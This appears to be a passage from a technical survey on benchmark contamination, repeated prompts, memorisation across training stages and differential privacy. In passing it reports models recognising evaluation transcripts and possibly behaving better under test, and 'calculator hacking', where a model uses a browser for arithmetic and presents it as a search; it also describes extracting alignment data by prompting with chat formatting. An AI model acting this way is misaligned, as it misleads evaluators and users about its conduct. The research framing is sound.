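Developers also make tests from user sessions, because a fixed benchmark covers only what its writers thought to ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that hand-picked prompts overrepresent failures the developer already knows about, and that models often recognise them as tests. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 which transcripts came from tests, it identified at least 98.9% of those from six groups of conventional tests but flagged only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user.

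Some tests come from failures in actual use. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that works on long tasks after it misbehaved, then built tests from the incidents. OpenAI found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour after deployment.

The conversations that make a realistic test are also good training data. If a developer splits them at random, most test conversations that belong to a cluster of copies will have a copy in the training set. Even without copies, the two sets come from the same people in the same weeks, so they share topics, ongoing projects and habits of phrasing. A model that learns these will serve those users better, but its test score will be a weaker guide to how well it would serve anyone else.

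### Repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes, has this problem on a large scale. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt the Arena sends to that model and could train on those prompts.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured how often prompts repeat on the Arena. The Arena removes duplicates from the data it publishes, so the paper used logs from Cohere, where many of its authors worked and whose models compete on the Arena. The logs covered November 2024 to April 2025 and contained 197,217 single-turn conversations. Deduplication removed 20.14% of the prompts on average and 26.5% in March, the highest monthly share. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% when also counting prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

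Some of the repetition within a month may come from how Cohere collected the data. When a battle paired two Cohere models, both received the same prompt, so the logs could contain it twice. Cohere was testing extra models in March, which may have contributed to the peak, although chance pairings would probably explain only a few percentage points. Such pairings can't explain the overlap between December and January.

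Developers have very unequal access to these prompts. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. Developers receive more prompts when they test several versions of a model. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

To estimate how much the data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training mix. Each run lasted 1,300 steps, with 128 examples per step. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that the Arena's organisers selected from users' conversations. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

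| Arena share of the training mix | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, did not improve. The researchers consider the gain a conservative estimate, because they did not tune the training and large developers probably have much more Arena data.

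### Copying or learning the style

The model may have seen some of the ArenaHard prompts, or close copies of them, during training. It may also have learned what Arena visitors tend to ask and what kind of answer they like. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the training data and the test come from the same website. The paper doesn't report any check for the 500 test prompts in the training mix.

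A rough calculation suggests that copying explains only part of the gain. Suppose 9% of the test prompts had a close match in training, as in the December and January data, and the model went from winning 23.5% of those comparisons to winning all of them. The overall win rate would rise by 0.09 × 76.5, or about 7 points, compared with the 26 points observed. But the true overlap could be much higher, because every ArenaHard prompt began as an Arena conversation and the training mix might include the originals.

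A better experiment would remove every conversation that resembles an ArenaHard prompt, retrain the model and measure how much of the gain remains. Testing on Arena prompts from later months would also help, provided the researchers removed the prompts that recur.

The paper presents the flat MMLU score as a sign of overfitting, but a model could become much more useful in conversation without getting better at multiple-choice exams. Testing the model on prompts from a different group of chatbot users would show more clearly whether the gain is specific to the Arena.

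### The organisers' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the 112% gain is not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, with no human votes. LMArena is right that nobody measured the effect on a real Arena score. But LMArena, which runs the Arena, also published ArenaHard, and its results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's human rankings. That correlation may be weaker for a model trained on Arena data, so the size of the effect on human votes is unknown. The reply does not dispute the figures on repeated prompts.

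Much of the dispute is about private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 unreleased Meta models on the Arena in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, even if the versions are identical. The paper estimates the average benefit as:

bias = σ √(2 ln N)

Here N is the number of versions and σ is the standard error of one score, about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. With 50 identical versions, the formula gives 17.7 points. This is somewhat too high because the formula overestimates when N is this small, and an exact calculation gives about 14. LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points and says it disappears as new votes come in.

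The versions' true scores usually differ, though. If those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper's estimate rises to about 56 points, and more votes will not remove most of those points. LMArena replies that a benchmark should help developers find their best model, which is reasonable, but the winner is the version that Arena visitors like best. Selecting it fits the model to those visitors' preferences without adding any of their text to the training data, so a search for copies would find nothing.

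Willison criticised the Arena's first responses for not addressing this selective publication. In its longer reply, LMArena said any developer may test several versions. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. New votes are a good safeguard against lucky scores, but some will be on prompts that developers have already seen.

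### RewardBench 2 and unreleased prompts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test for reward models. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from previously unreleased WildChat conversations. The rest come from an existing safety dataset or from the researchers. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

The researchers used the Tülu 3 decontamination tools to compare their prompts with twenty widely used tests and made sure that none overlapped. Overlap would cause a problem particular to reward models. A developer uses a reward model to improve a language model, then tests the language model on benchmarks such as GSM8K. If the reward model's test shares questions with those benchmarks, a leak can raise both scores and make the reward model's test appear to predict benchmark results better than it does.

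The correlation is more convincing when the prompts are separate. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. RewardBench 2 was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning, which also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family.

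Unreleased prompts also prevent a reward model from scoring well just because it trained on public prompt collections. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on the first RewardBench, although much of the drop must come from the harder format. Scores on the two tests agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained themselves, which is a more specific sign of overfitting to the first test.

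The new test, RewardBench 2, also supports the suspicion that the Skywork reward models' small gain after decontamination was noise. The larger model scores 75.8 on it before decontamination and 75.3 after.

An unreleased prompt can still have a near-copy in the released part of WildChat, where some templates occur tens of thousands of times. Comparing the prompts with other tests would not find these copies, so a developer who trains on WildChat needs to search for them separately. The protection from using unreleased prompts also weakens once the benchmark is public.

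### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI uses recent conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they call deployment simulation:

- The program picks a user's message at random from recent traffic and deletes everything after it.
- The new model reads the conversation up to that point and writes the next answer.
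- Another model checks the answer for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.
- The share of bad answers becomes the forecast, which the researchers compare with real traffic after the release.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with account details and identifying information automatically removed. About 700,000 of these date from after the release of GPT-5.4, the last model in the study, and were used to check the study's forecasts. The study excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

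Across several releases, deployment simulation's median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing test, a collection of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before.

The method did less well against a simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers had predicted that their method would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. It came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average result on the statistical measure they had chosen in advance was slightly worse. Its advantage was in the categories whose rates changed by at least half, where it came closer in eight of 11. These changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

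The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

### Whether the model had trained on them

The replayed conversations come only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, which also makes the conversations eligible for training. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations from December 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI released the model in March. The paper does not say whether any of these conversations were in GPT-5.4's training data, and it describes no check for this.

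Overlap would probably make the forecasts too low. A model that had trained on a conversation, perhaps along with the user's complaint about the old answer, should handle it better than a new conversation. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in 12 categories, too high in seven and correct in one. This is very weak evidence of overlap, since an imperfect simulation could produce the same pattern.

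One of the paper's experiments, run for another reason, puts a rough limit on the effect. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from conversations after its release, which it could not have trained on, and compared the results with those from the older conversations. In the simulation, the rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. This difference includes any effect of training on the older conversations and any change in what users asked, and the two could partly cancel out.

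OpenAI could measure the effect of overlap directly by keeping a random sample of conversations out of training. Overlap would not be a concern if the new model behaved as well on these as on training conversations from the same weeks.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could substitute for them. They had five OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the ChatGPT rate, which is close enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones.

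Williams and colleagues report a smaller comparison with three of the models. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and few resemble the longer tasks that people now give to AI agents. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to such tasks. Even so, GPT-5.1 did calculator hacking about as often in the replayed conversations as it had in real use. The original conversations can't have contained examples of this behaviour, because it first appeared with GPT-5.1.

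The study also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging the answers. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations. The two rankings of those 11 models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

Sheahan and Carroll do not say whether any of these models had trained on WildChat, which is public and popular as training data. This matters most when comparing companies, because a developer that trained on WildChat might get better results than one that left it out. The agreement with Petri makes a large effect less likely, since Petri's conversations are artificial. Unreleased WildChat conversations, like those in RewardBench 2, would be a better control. If a model behaved better on the released conversations than on unreleased ones from the same months,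 it had probably trained on the released ones.

### Splitting by date, user or cluster

A split by date uses conversations from before a cut-off for training and later ones for testing. It resembles real use, since a released model answers new conversations, and it needs no information about users. But if the cut-off were the end of December, many January prompts would already be in the training set, judging by the Arena data. The 7.3% figure isn't their exact share, because it counts December prompts that returned in January, not January prompts with an earlier copy. More January prompts probably have a copy somewhere in the previous year than in December alone. Leaving a gap of a few weeks before the test period would remove many retries and prompts about news stories, but not the riddles and standard prompts that people send every month.

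Changes in traffic also make the results of a date split harder to interpret. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that English fell from over 80% of Arena prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, and that Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that had memorised nothing could still score lower after the cut-off because users were asking different things. The paper raises a similar objection to the Arena retiring models without notice. By April 2025, 205 of the Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, so their scores reflected an older mix of prompts.

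Splitting by user, as two of the WildChat projects in Section 4 did, also keeps the model from scoring better because it trained on the same person's projects and style, including similarities that text matching would miss. But the developer has to know which conversations came from the same user, and privacy measures often remove that information. One solution is to assign each user to training or testing and label their conversations accordingly before deleting the user's identity.

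Splitting the data by near-duplicate cluster, the remedy described in Section 4 for preference pairs, works only as well as the method used to match near-duplicates. For user conversations, it also requires access to the data from every training stage.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Split by date | Training on conversations from the test period | Prompts that recur; returning users |
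| Split by user | Learning one person's projects and habits | Prompts that many people copy |
| Split by cluster | Copies that the matching method finds | Missed paraphrases; the same user's other conversations |
| Scores with and without matches | Nothing, but it shows how much the matches affect the result | Whatever the matching method misses |

These safeguards work best together. A developer could choose a recent test period, exclude any users it can identify in the training data, and then search all the training data for near-copies of the remaining conversations. The test set would then be smaller and contain fewer conversations from regular users, whose requests may differ from those of new users.

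The developer should also report the score with and without matched items. Suppose 9% of test prompts have a match in training, and the model wins 80% of comparisons on those and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 52.7%, so removing the matches lowers it by 2.7 points. But some of the 30-point gap between matched and unmatched prompts may exist because popular prompts are easier. An older model that had trained on none of the conversations would provide a baseline. If it won 60% on the matched prompts and 50% on the others, about 10 points of the new model's gap would reflect easier prompts. The other 20 points would suggest that overlap raised the new model's overall score by about 1.8 points.

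Small test sets can't support this comparison. In a set of 500 prompts, 9% is only 45, and a win rate near 50% on 45 prompts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Removing matched prompts also makes the test less like real use, because the requests people repeat most are the most likely to be removed. This is a particular problem for deployment simulation, which aims to measure how often something happens across all conversations. A better approach is to reserve whole clusters for testing before training begins and keep every copy in them out of the training data. The test can then include common requests as often as users make them.

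## Memorisation at each training stage

Copies left after deduplication can make the model more likely to reproduce a text. The size of the increase depends on the number of copies, the training stage that used them, and how researchers measure memorisation.

### How researchers measure it

The simplest test of memorisation is exact continuation. Researchers give the model the first part of a training text, often 50 tokens, and check whether its most likely continuation matches the next part word for word. The test misses any text that the model would reproduce only after a different prompt.

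An exact-match test also misses memorised text if the model changes one comma. A looser test uses edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. This number is divided by the length of the longer text, and a common cut-off is 0.1. If the model writes "The council voted on Thursday to rebuild the harbour wall" and the original has "Tuesday", the distance is two edits in 57 characters, or about 0.04, so the sentence counts as memorised.

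Neither test shows that the model learned the text from that particular record. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a line of code that stops at "range(10". Almost any code model will close the bracket, whatever it trained on. The paper therefore counts an example as memorised only if the trained model reproduces it and a control model that never saw it does not. Training a separate control for every example would take too much compute, so the paper uses one control that saw none of the tested examples.

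Near-duplicates can distort this comparison. If the control's training data lacks the exact record but contains a lightly edited copy, the control may also reproduce the text, making memorised text seem easy to guess. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) deals with the same weakness in tests of whether a particular record was in the training data.

Those tests, called membership inference, can detect traces of a text even when the model can't reproduce it. This section reports their results as detectability, which is the ranking score from Section 6. Guessing scores 0.5.

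### The effect of repetition

Two papers from 2022 established that repetition increases memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, by Carlini and colleagues, measured this increase. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on a deduplication tool, summarises the result as log-linear growth, meaning that each doubling of the number of copies adds about the same amount to the share of texts memorised. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, by Kandpal and colleagues, found that models reproduce repeated sequences more often. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), early studies also found some memorisation of texts with few or no duplicates, but these studies counted only exact matches as duplicates.

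Both papers used copies that happened to be in the data. A text that occurs 500 times on the web may also be easy to predict, like a licence notice, so it is hard to isolate the effect of repetition. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text. They removed 7,540 web documents that matched the texts they planned to insert, then inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions, most of them 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The table shows how detectable the inserted texts were in the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, using only the model's prediction error on each text.

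| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Templated biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One copy was barely detectable and 64 were almost always detectable, so cutting a cluster from 64 copies to one makes a large difference, while cutting it from four to one has little effect. A more sensitive test raised the figure for four copies of an MMLU question to 0.73. Tests that require the model to write out the text are less sensitive. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, prediction error showed a significant effect at four copies, but exact reproduction did not until 16.

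The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, and the larger models memorised texts after fewer copies. In a set of smaller models, the researchers inserted the texts during only part of the training run. The finished model showed no memorisation of texts inserted in the first quarter, but it memorised texts inserted in the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early. User conversations mostly arrive late, in midtraining, SFT and RLHF, which looks like the worst position for privacy, but this is an extrapolation because the experiment covered only pretraining.

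The inserted chat logs are the closest thing in the study to user sessions. Each came from a person with an invented personality and a random username. When the researchers described a personality and asked which of ten usernames it belonged to, the larger model chose correctly up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing. The models did little better than chance when given a username and asked for the personality. Biographies leaked far more than chat logs. When a biography had 16 copies, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens filled in a missing detail almost every time if the attacker knew the rest of the biography, but much less often if the attacker knew only the name.

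One of Hubble's results also supports the Marin developers' explanation, in Section 6, of why leaked GSM8K questions lowered a model's score. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a language test, in multiple-choice format, then tested them as fill-in-the-blank questions. Accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose.

### Repeated details in fine-tuning data

A personal detail can repeat even when no two records resemble each other. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, studied this with 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which contained 24,480 different email addresses, one of them 879 times. After fine-tuning a model on the emails, they gave it 16,000 prompts taken from ordinary web text and counted how many of the addresses it produced.

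The first remedy tested deleted email headers with repeated addresses. The second kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced every later one with an invented address in the same format. On average over training, deletion reduced the share of leaked addresses by 69%, and replacement reduced it by 81%. Replacement also did less damage to the model's predictions, raising perplexity by 6%, compared with 24% for deletion.

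Both models leaked few addresses in absolute terms. On average, the untreated model leaked 0.31% of them, or about 75, and the model trained with replacements leaked 0.05%, or about 12. The prompts did not target particular addresses, so a determined attacker might extract more. A user who signs every message with a name and telephone number creates the same kind of repetition, and deduplication tools that compare whole records will miss it. Invented replacements are also risky because one could belong to a real person.

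### The Mosaic Memory

Many near-duplicates are too different from the original for a deduplication program to catch. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether such copies still help a model memorise the original. They had a language model write 100 sequences of 100 tokens each and inserted ten copies of each sequence into a public-domain book. One copy was the original, and in the other nine they replaced a fixed number of tokens with plausible alternatives, choosing different positions in each copy.

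They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model for one pass over the 100 books (8.7 million tokens). To measure memorisation, they divided the model's prediction error on each original sequence by the error of a second model that had not been trained on the books. A low ratio means the fine-tuned model predicts the sequence better than its difficulty would suggest. Detectability is the chance that an inserted sequence has a lower ratio than a similar sequence the researchers had left out.

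| Copies in the book | Detectability |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine copies with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine copies with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original only | 0.59 |

If altered copies had no effect, the second and third rows would also be 0.59. Nine copies with four changes each had almost as much effect as nine exact ones, and even copies with about a third of their tokens replaced had some effect. The last row is also a reason not to apply Hubble's finding about corpus size directly to fine-tuning. One copy in 8.7 million tokens was hard to detect, even though it is proportionally as frequent as 57,000 copies in 500 billion.

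These scores can't show how much one altered copy counts, because detectability doesn't rise in proportion to the number of copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) solve this in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, the latest version of the work, by also training models on one, two, three and more exact copies. They find how many exact copies give the same detectability as the altered set, then calculate the weight of each altered copy. A weight of 1 means it counts as much as an exact copy, and 0 means it has no effect. If nine altered copies each have a weight of 0.65, together with the original they count as about 1 + 9 × 0.65, or 6.9, exact copies.

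| Change to each 100-token copy | Weight |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Blocks shuffled so that 10% of token pairs change order | about 0.53 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

(The ranges for replaced tokens cover several models. The other rows are for GPT-Neo 1.3B.)

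The paper's headline figure of 0.8 therefore applies to light edits. Paraphrases had low weights, which rose with the number of four-token runs they shared with the original. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones, which garbles the meaning, left a weight of 0.43, higher than for any of the paraphrases. The models seem to have memorised mainly wording. Imperial College London's press article about the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, overstates the effect of rewording when it describes modified or reworded text as contributing nearly as much as exact copies.

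This makes redaction less protective than it looks. In Section 5, replacing five words in a 50-word passage made a MinHash match with the original practically impossible. But those five words are only a tenth of the passage, so each redacted copy could still have about 60% of the effect of an exact copy. The redacted copies reinforce only the words around the details the developer removed, but an unredacted copy elsewhere in the data could supply those details.

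### Altered copies in real data

To see how common altered copies are, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset already deduplicated by removing documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8. More than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times. They took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, scanned 5% of the dataset for altered copies and scaled up the counts. They estimated that each sequence had, on average, about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50.

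Some of these came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. Deleting exact repeats of 50 tokens, as Lee and colleagues did, would still leave an average sequence with about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits of it. The researchers chose sequences with many copies, so the figures don't show how many altered copies a typical private message has. It probably has very few, unless the user sent it again or quoted it in every later turn.

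In Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained some models on several rewordings of each biography instead of exact copies, and the models still revealed personal details. When there were many versions, the larger model was better at supplying a detail from the name alone than the model trained on exact copies. These results seem to differ from those of Shilov and colleagues because this test measured recall of facts, while theirs measured recall of wording. Rewording a sentence about someone's birthplace usually leaves the place name intact. A set of paraphrases may therefore be as harmful to privacy as exact copies, although it is less likely to make a model reproduce a whole passage.

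Altered copies also complicate deletion after training. Unlearning methods are meant to make a model forget chosen texts without retraining it from scratch. Wei and colleagues tested three of them on texts with 256 copies, and each damaged the model's memory of similar texts it was supposed to keep. If a developer names only the exact record to forget, the model may also retain what it learned from near-copies.

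### What survives RLHF

Much less research covers the later stages. Pappu and colleagues traced the same examples through each stage of RLHF for a model that completes code. They had Gemini Ultra write 6,554 short Python programs. From each of 3,562 programs, they chose a random line for the model to reproduce. The other 2,992 programs open a file. In about half of these, they replaced the file's path with one of 100 invented paths containing a person's name, as a stand-in for private information.

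The researchers excluded lines shorter than ten tokens and lines that closely resembled the prompt. They counted an example as memorised if the model's answer contained text within an edit distance of 0.1 of the original and the control model's answer did not. Most of the experiments used Gemini Nano-1, with 1.8 billion parameters.

| How the model learned from the examples | Lines of code memorised | Private file paths reproduced |
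|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward-model training, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The direct preference method was identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. For lines of code, IPO led to about 20 times as much memorisation as the reward-model route. For file paths, it led to far less memorisation than fine-tuning, a contrast that the paper does not explain. The IPO runs used different models from those in the other two rows, so small differences between the percentages mean little, but the large gap between IPO and the reward-model route is probably real.

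In a separate experiment, the researchers used the examples only as prompts for reinforcement learning. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether it produced the next 50. After 70 passes over the data, it had memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts. In tests with larger models and other datasets, including ordinary conversation, the rate stayed below 1%.

### Why the reward passes on so little text

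SFT and IPO both work directly on the probability of the example text. In RLHF, only the reward model reads the preference data, and the language model learns from a single score for each of its own answers. The algorithm maximises

average reward - α × KL(new model ‖ fine-tuned model)

Here KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

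The language model therefore has to write a private line by chance before the reward can make that exact line more likely. If the line has 20 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.3, the chance of writing the whole line is 0.3^20, or about one in 29 billion. Rewarding a partly correct line could in principle lead the model towards the rest, but a single score gives little information about which tokens to change. The penalty also discourages shifts towards unusual text.

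The reward can still pass on general features of the examples. When Pappu and colleagues set a very weak penalty, the model learned to answer every prompt with `#`, the Python comment symbol. The examples all had a positive label, and 40% to 50% of their lines were comments, so the reward model had presumably learned to score comments highly. Even with a reward model trained only on the file-path examples, the weak penalty produced no clear case of memorisation.

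Reward models trained on the file-path examples clearly separated the positive examples from the negative ones, while a reward model not trained on them gave both groups similar scores. Someone with access to a published reward model might therefore be able to test whether it was trained on a particular preference pair, even though the model can't output the text.

### Memorised text from earlier stages

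Reinforcement learning does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier. In another run, fine-tuning left 319 lines of code memorised, and between 43% and 47% of them were still memorised after reinforcement learning, depending on the penalty. This is slightly less than half, although the paper's abstract describes it as a majority. The penalty had a larger effect on the memorisation of file paths. The fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8% of completions. After reinforcement learning, the rate was unchanged with a strong penalty, but fell to 46.8% with a medium one and 12.6% with a weak one.

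In the 2024 version of their paper, Pappu and colleagues suggest that developers could include user data in reward-model training because the risk is low. This is reasonable if the data is used nowhere else. If the developer also copies each chosen answer into the SFT set, as in the harbour example, the low risk of reward-model training does not protect those answers.

The study did not vary the number of copies, so it can't show how many repeats would change these percentages. Each invented file path appeared in about 15 examples on average, which may be one reason fine-tuning led the model to reproduce so many of them, but the paths also differed from the code lines in length and content. The 70 passes over the reinforcement learning prompts come closest to a test of repetition, and they suggest that these prompts can repeat many times with little verbatim memorisation. *Rethinking "RL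 Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) notes that the original DAPO dataset of reinforcement learning problems contains each prompt 100 times. Removing the copies left 17,391 prompts.

### Extracting alignment data

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) report less reassuring results in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They gave OLMo 2 13B, an open chat model, only the formatting that precedes a user's message and let it write the rest. Researchers had already used this technique to make datasets such as Magpie Ultra (Section 6). Since this formatting first appears in post-training, Barbero and colleagues expected the model to reproduce post-training data.

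Researchers generated a million samples from a model and used embeddings to compare each with the 939,000 records in its SFT data. They counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 as a match, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. In one match, the model reproduced a multiple-choice maths question with its correct answer and explanation but changed the incorrect options. The embedding similarity was 0.99, but the similarity based on edit distance was only 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9. The researchers estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the data that can be extracted. Records with many similar versions in the data, such as variants of one reasoning problem, seemed more likely to be extracted.

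The extracted data was also useful for training. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted samples and compared it with the developers' own SFT model, which was trained on the original data. The new model scored higher on GSM8K (78.5% compared with 74.1%) but lower on an instruction-following test (50.3% compared with 65.6%). A competitor could therefore recover much of the value of a secret SFT set without recovering its exact wording. But the attack requires control over the formatting, which companies don't normally give users of closed models.

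The researchers then studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained from Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning on public maths problems. Among 100,000 samples, they found some of the training questions word for word. The probability of many training questions had risen during reinforcement learning, in some cases from about 10^-11 (once in 100 billion samples) to about 10^-5 (once in 100,000).

### Whether the studies conflict

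The papers disagree mostly because they define memorisation differently. Pappu and colleagues asked whether a model would complete a particular text almost exactly when the control could not. Barbero and colleagues asked whether anything the model wrote resembled any training record in meaning. The large extraction from OLMo 2 also involved SFT data, and Pappu and colleagues found substantial memorisation at that stage too. Barbero and colleagues did not test whether text can leak through a reward model.

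The results on reinforcement learning prompts are also compatible, because some samples can be found word for word even when the memorisation rate is low. Open-Reasoner-Zero had 142,770 training samples, so a rate of 0.5% would still amount to about 700 memorised samples.

The results differ in how strongly they show that training on a record caused the match. The embedding comparison has no control model, and many maths questions resemble one another. Even when the researchers gave OLMo 2 only a start-of-text marker, the average similarity to the closest SFT record was 0.86, compared with 0.89 for the full formatting. Running the same search on a pre-SFT version of OLMo 2 would show how many matches occur without that training.

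The questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero have a similar problem, because Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 could already complete many public maths questions. The increase in probability is better evidence that reinforcement learning had an effect, but training may simply have made all maths questions more likely after that formatting. Testing comparable questions left out of training would help to separate the two explanations.

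The stricter test is more relevant for private text, because a telephone number with three wrong digits is of little use to an attacker. But reproducing only the meaning of a secret collection of prompts, or of the sensitive facts in a conversation, can be enough to cause harm, and string matching understates that risk.

### Differential privacy and repeated records

*Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), a paper on the SwiftKey keyboard, describes differential privacy as a guarantee that no single data point heavily influences the output. Formally, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

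P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, adding a user's record to the training data can raise the chance that the model will complete the user's address from, say, one in a million to at most 2.7 in a million.

The guarantee covers one record. If the address is in k records, removing it means changing all k, and applying the inequality once for each raises the factor from e^ε to e^(kε). With ten records and ε = 1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the limit rises from 2.7 in a million to 2.2%. The allowance δ also grows. These are worst-case limits, so the real leak may be much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a substantial one.

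Private training usually clips the gradient from each record to a maximum length and adds enough random noise to hide one record's contribution. Ten copies of a record in the same batch can move the model ten times as far in one direction, but the noise stays the same. If the copies fall in different batches, the model trains on the same text ten times.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy, on the same data mixture as Gemma 2. Its developers acknowledge that it is less capable than non-private models. They also warn that applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because it leaves the pretraining data unprotected. Private pretraining, however, gives no guarantee for conversations that a developer adds later.

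*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points out that VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each training sequence. If the harbour article is in 50 sequences, the ε for the article as a whole is 50 times as large. The paper audits how often a sensitive text must be repeated before someone can extract it from a model. It includes VaultGemma partly to see whether private pretraining changes how a model responds to sensitive data in later fine-tuning.

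Developers can choose a larger unit of protection. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the prompt as the unit. That suits reinforcement learning, where each record is a prompt, but someone who resends a request five times has five records. User-level privacy treats everything from one person as a single unit, so the developer has to limit that person's total influence and usually add more noise. The developer also has to know who wrote each record, as when splitting test data by user.

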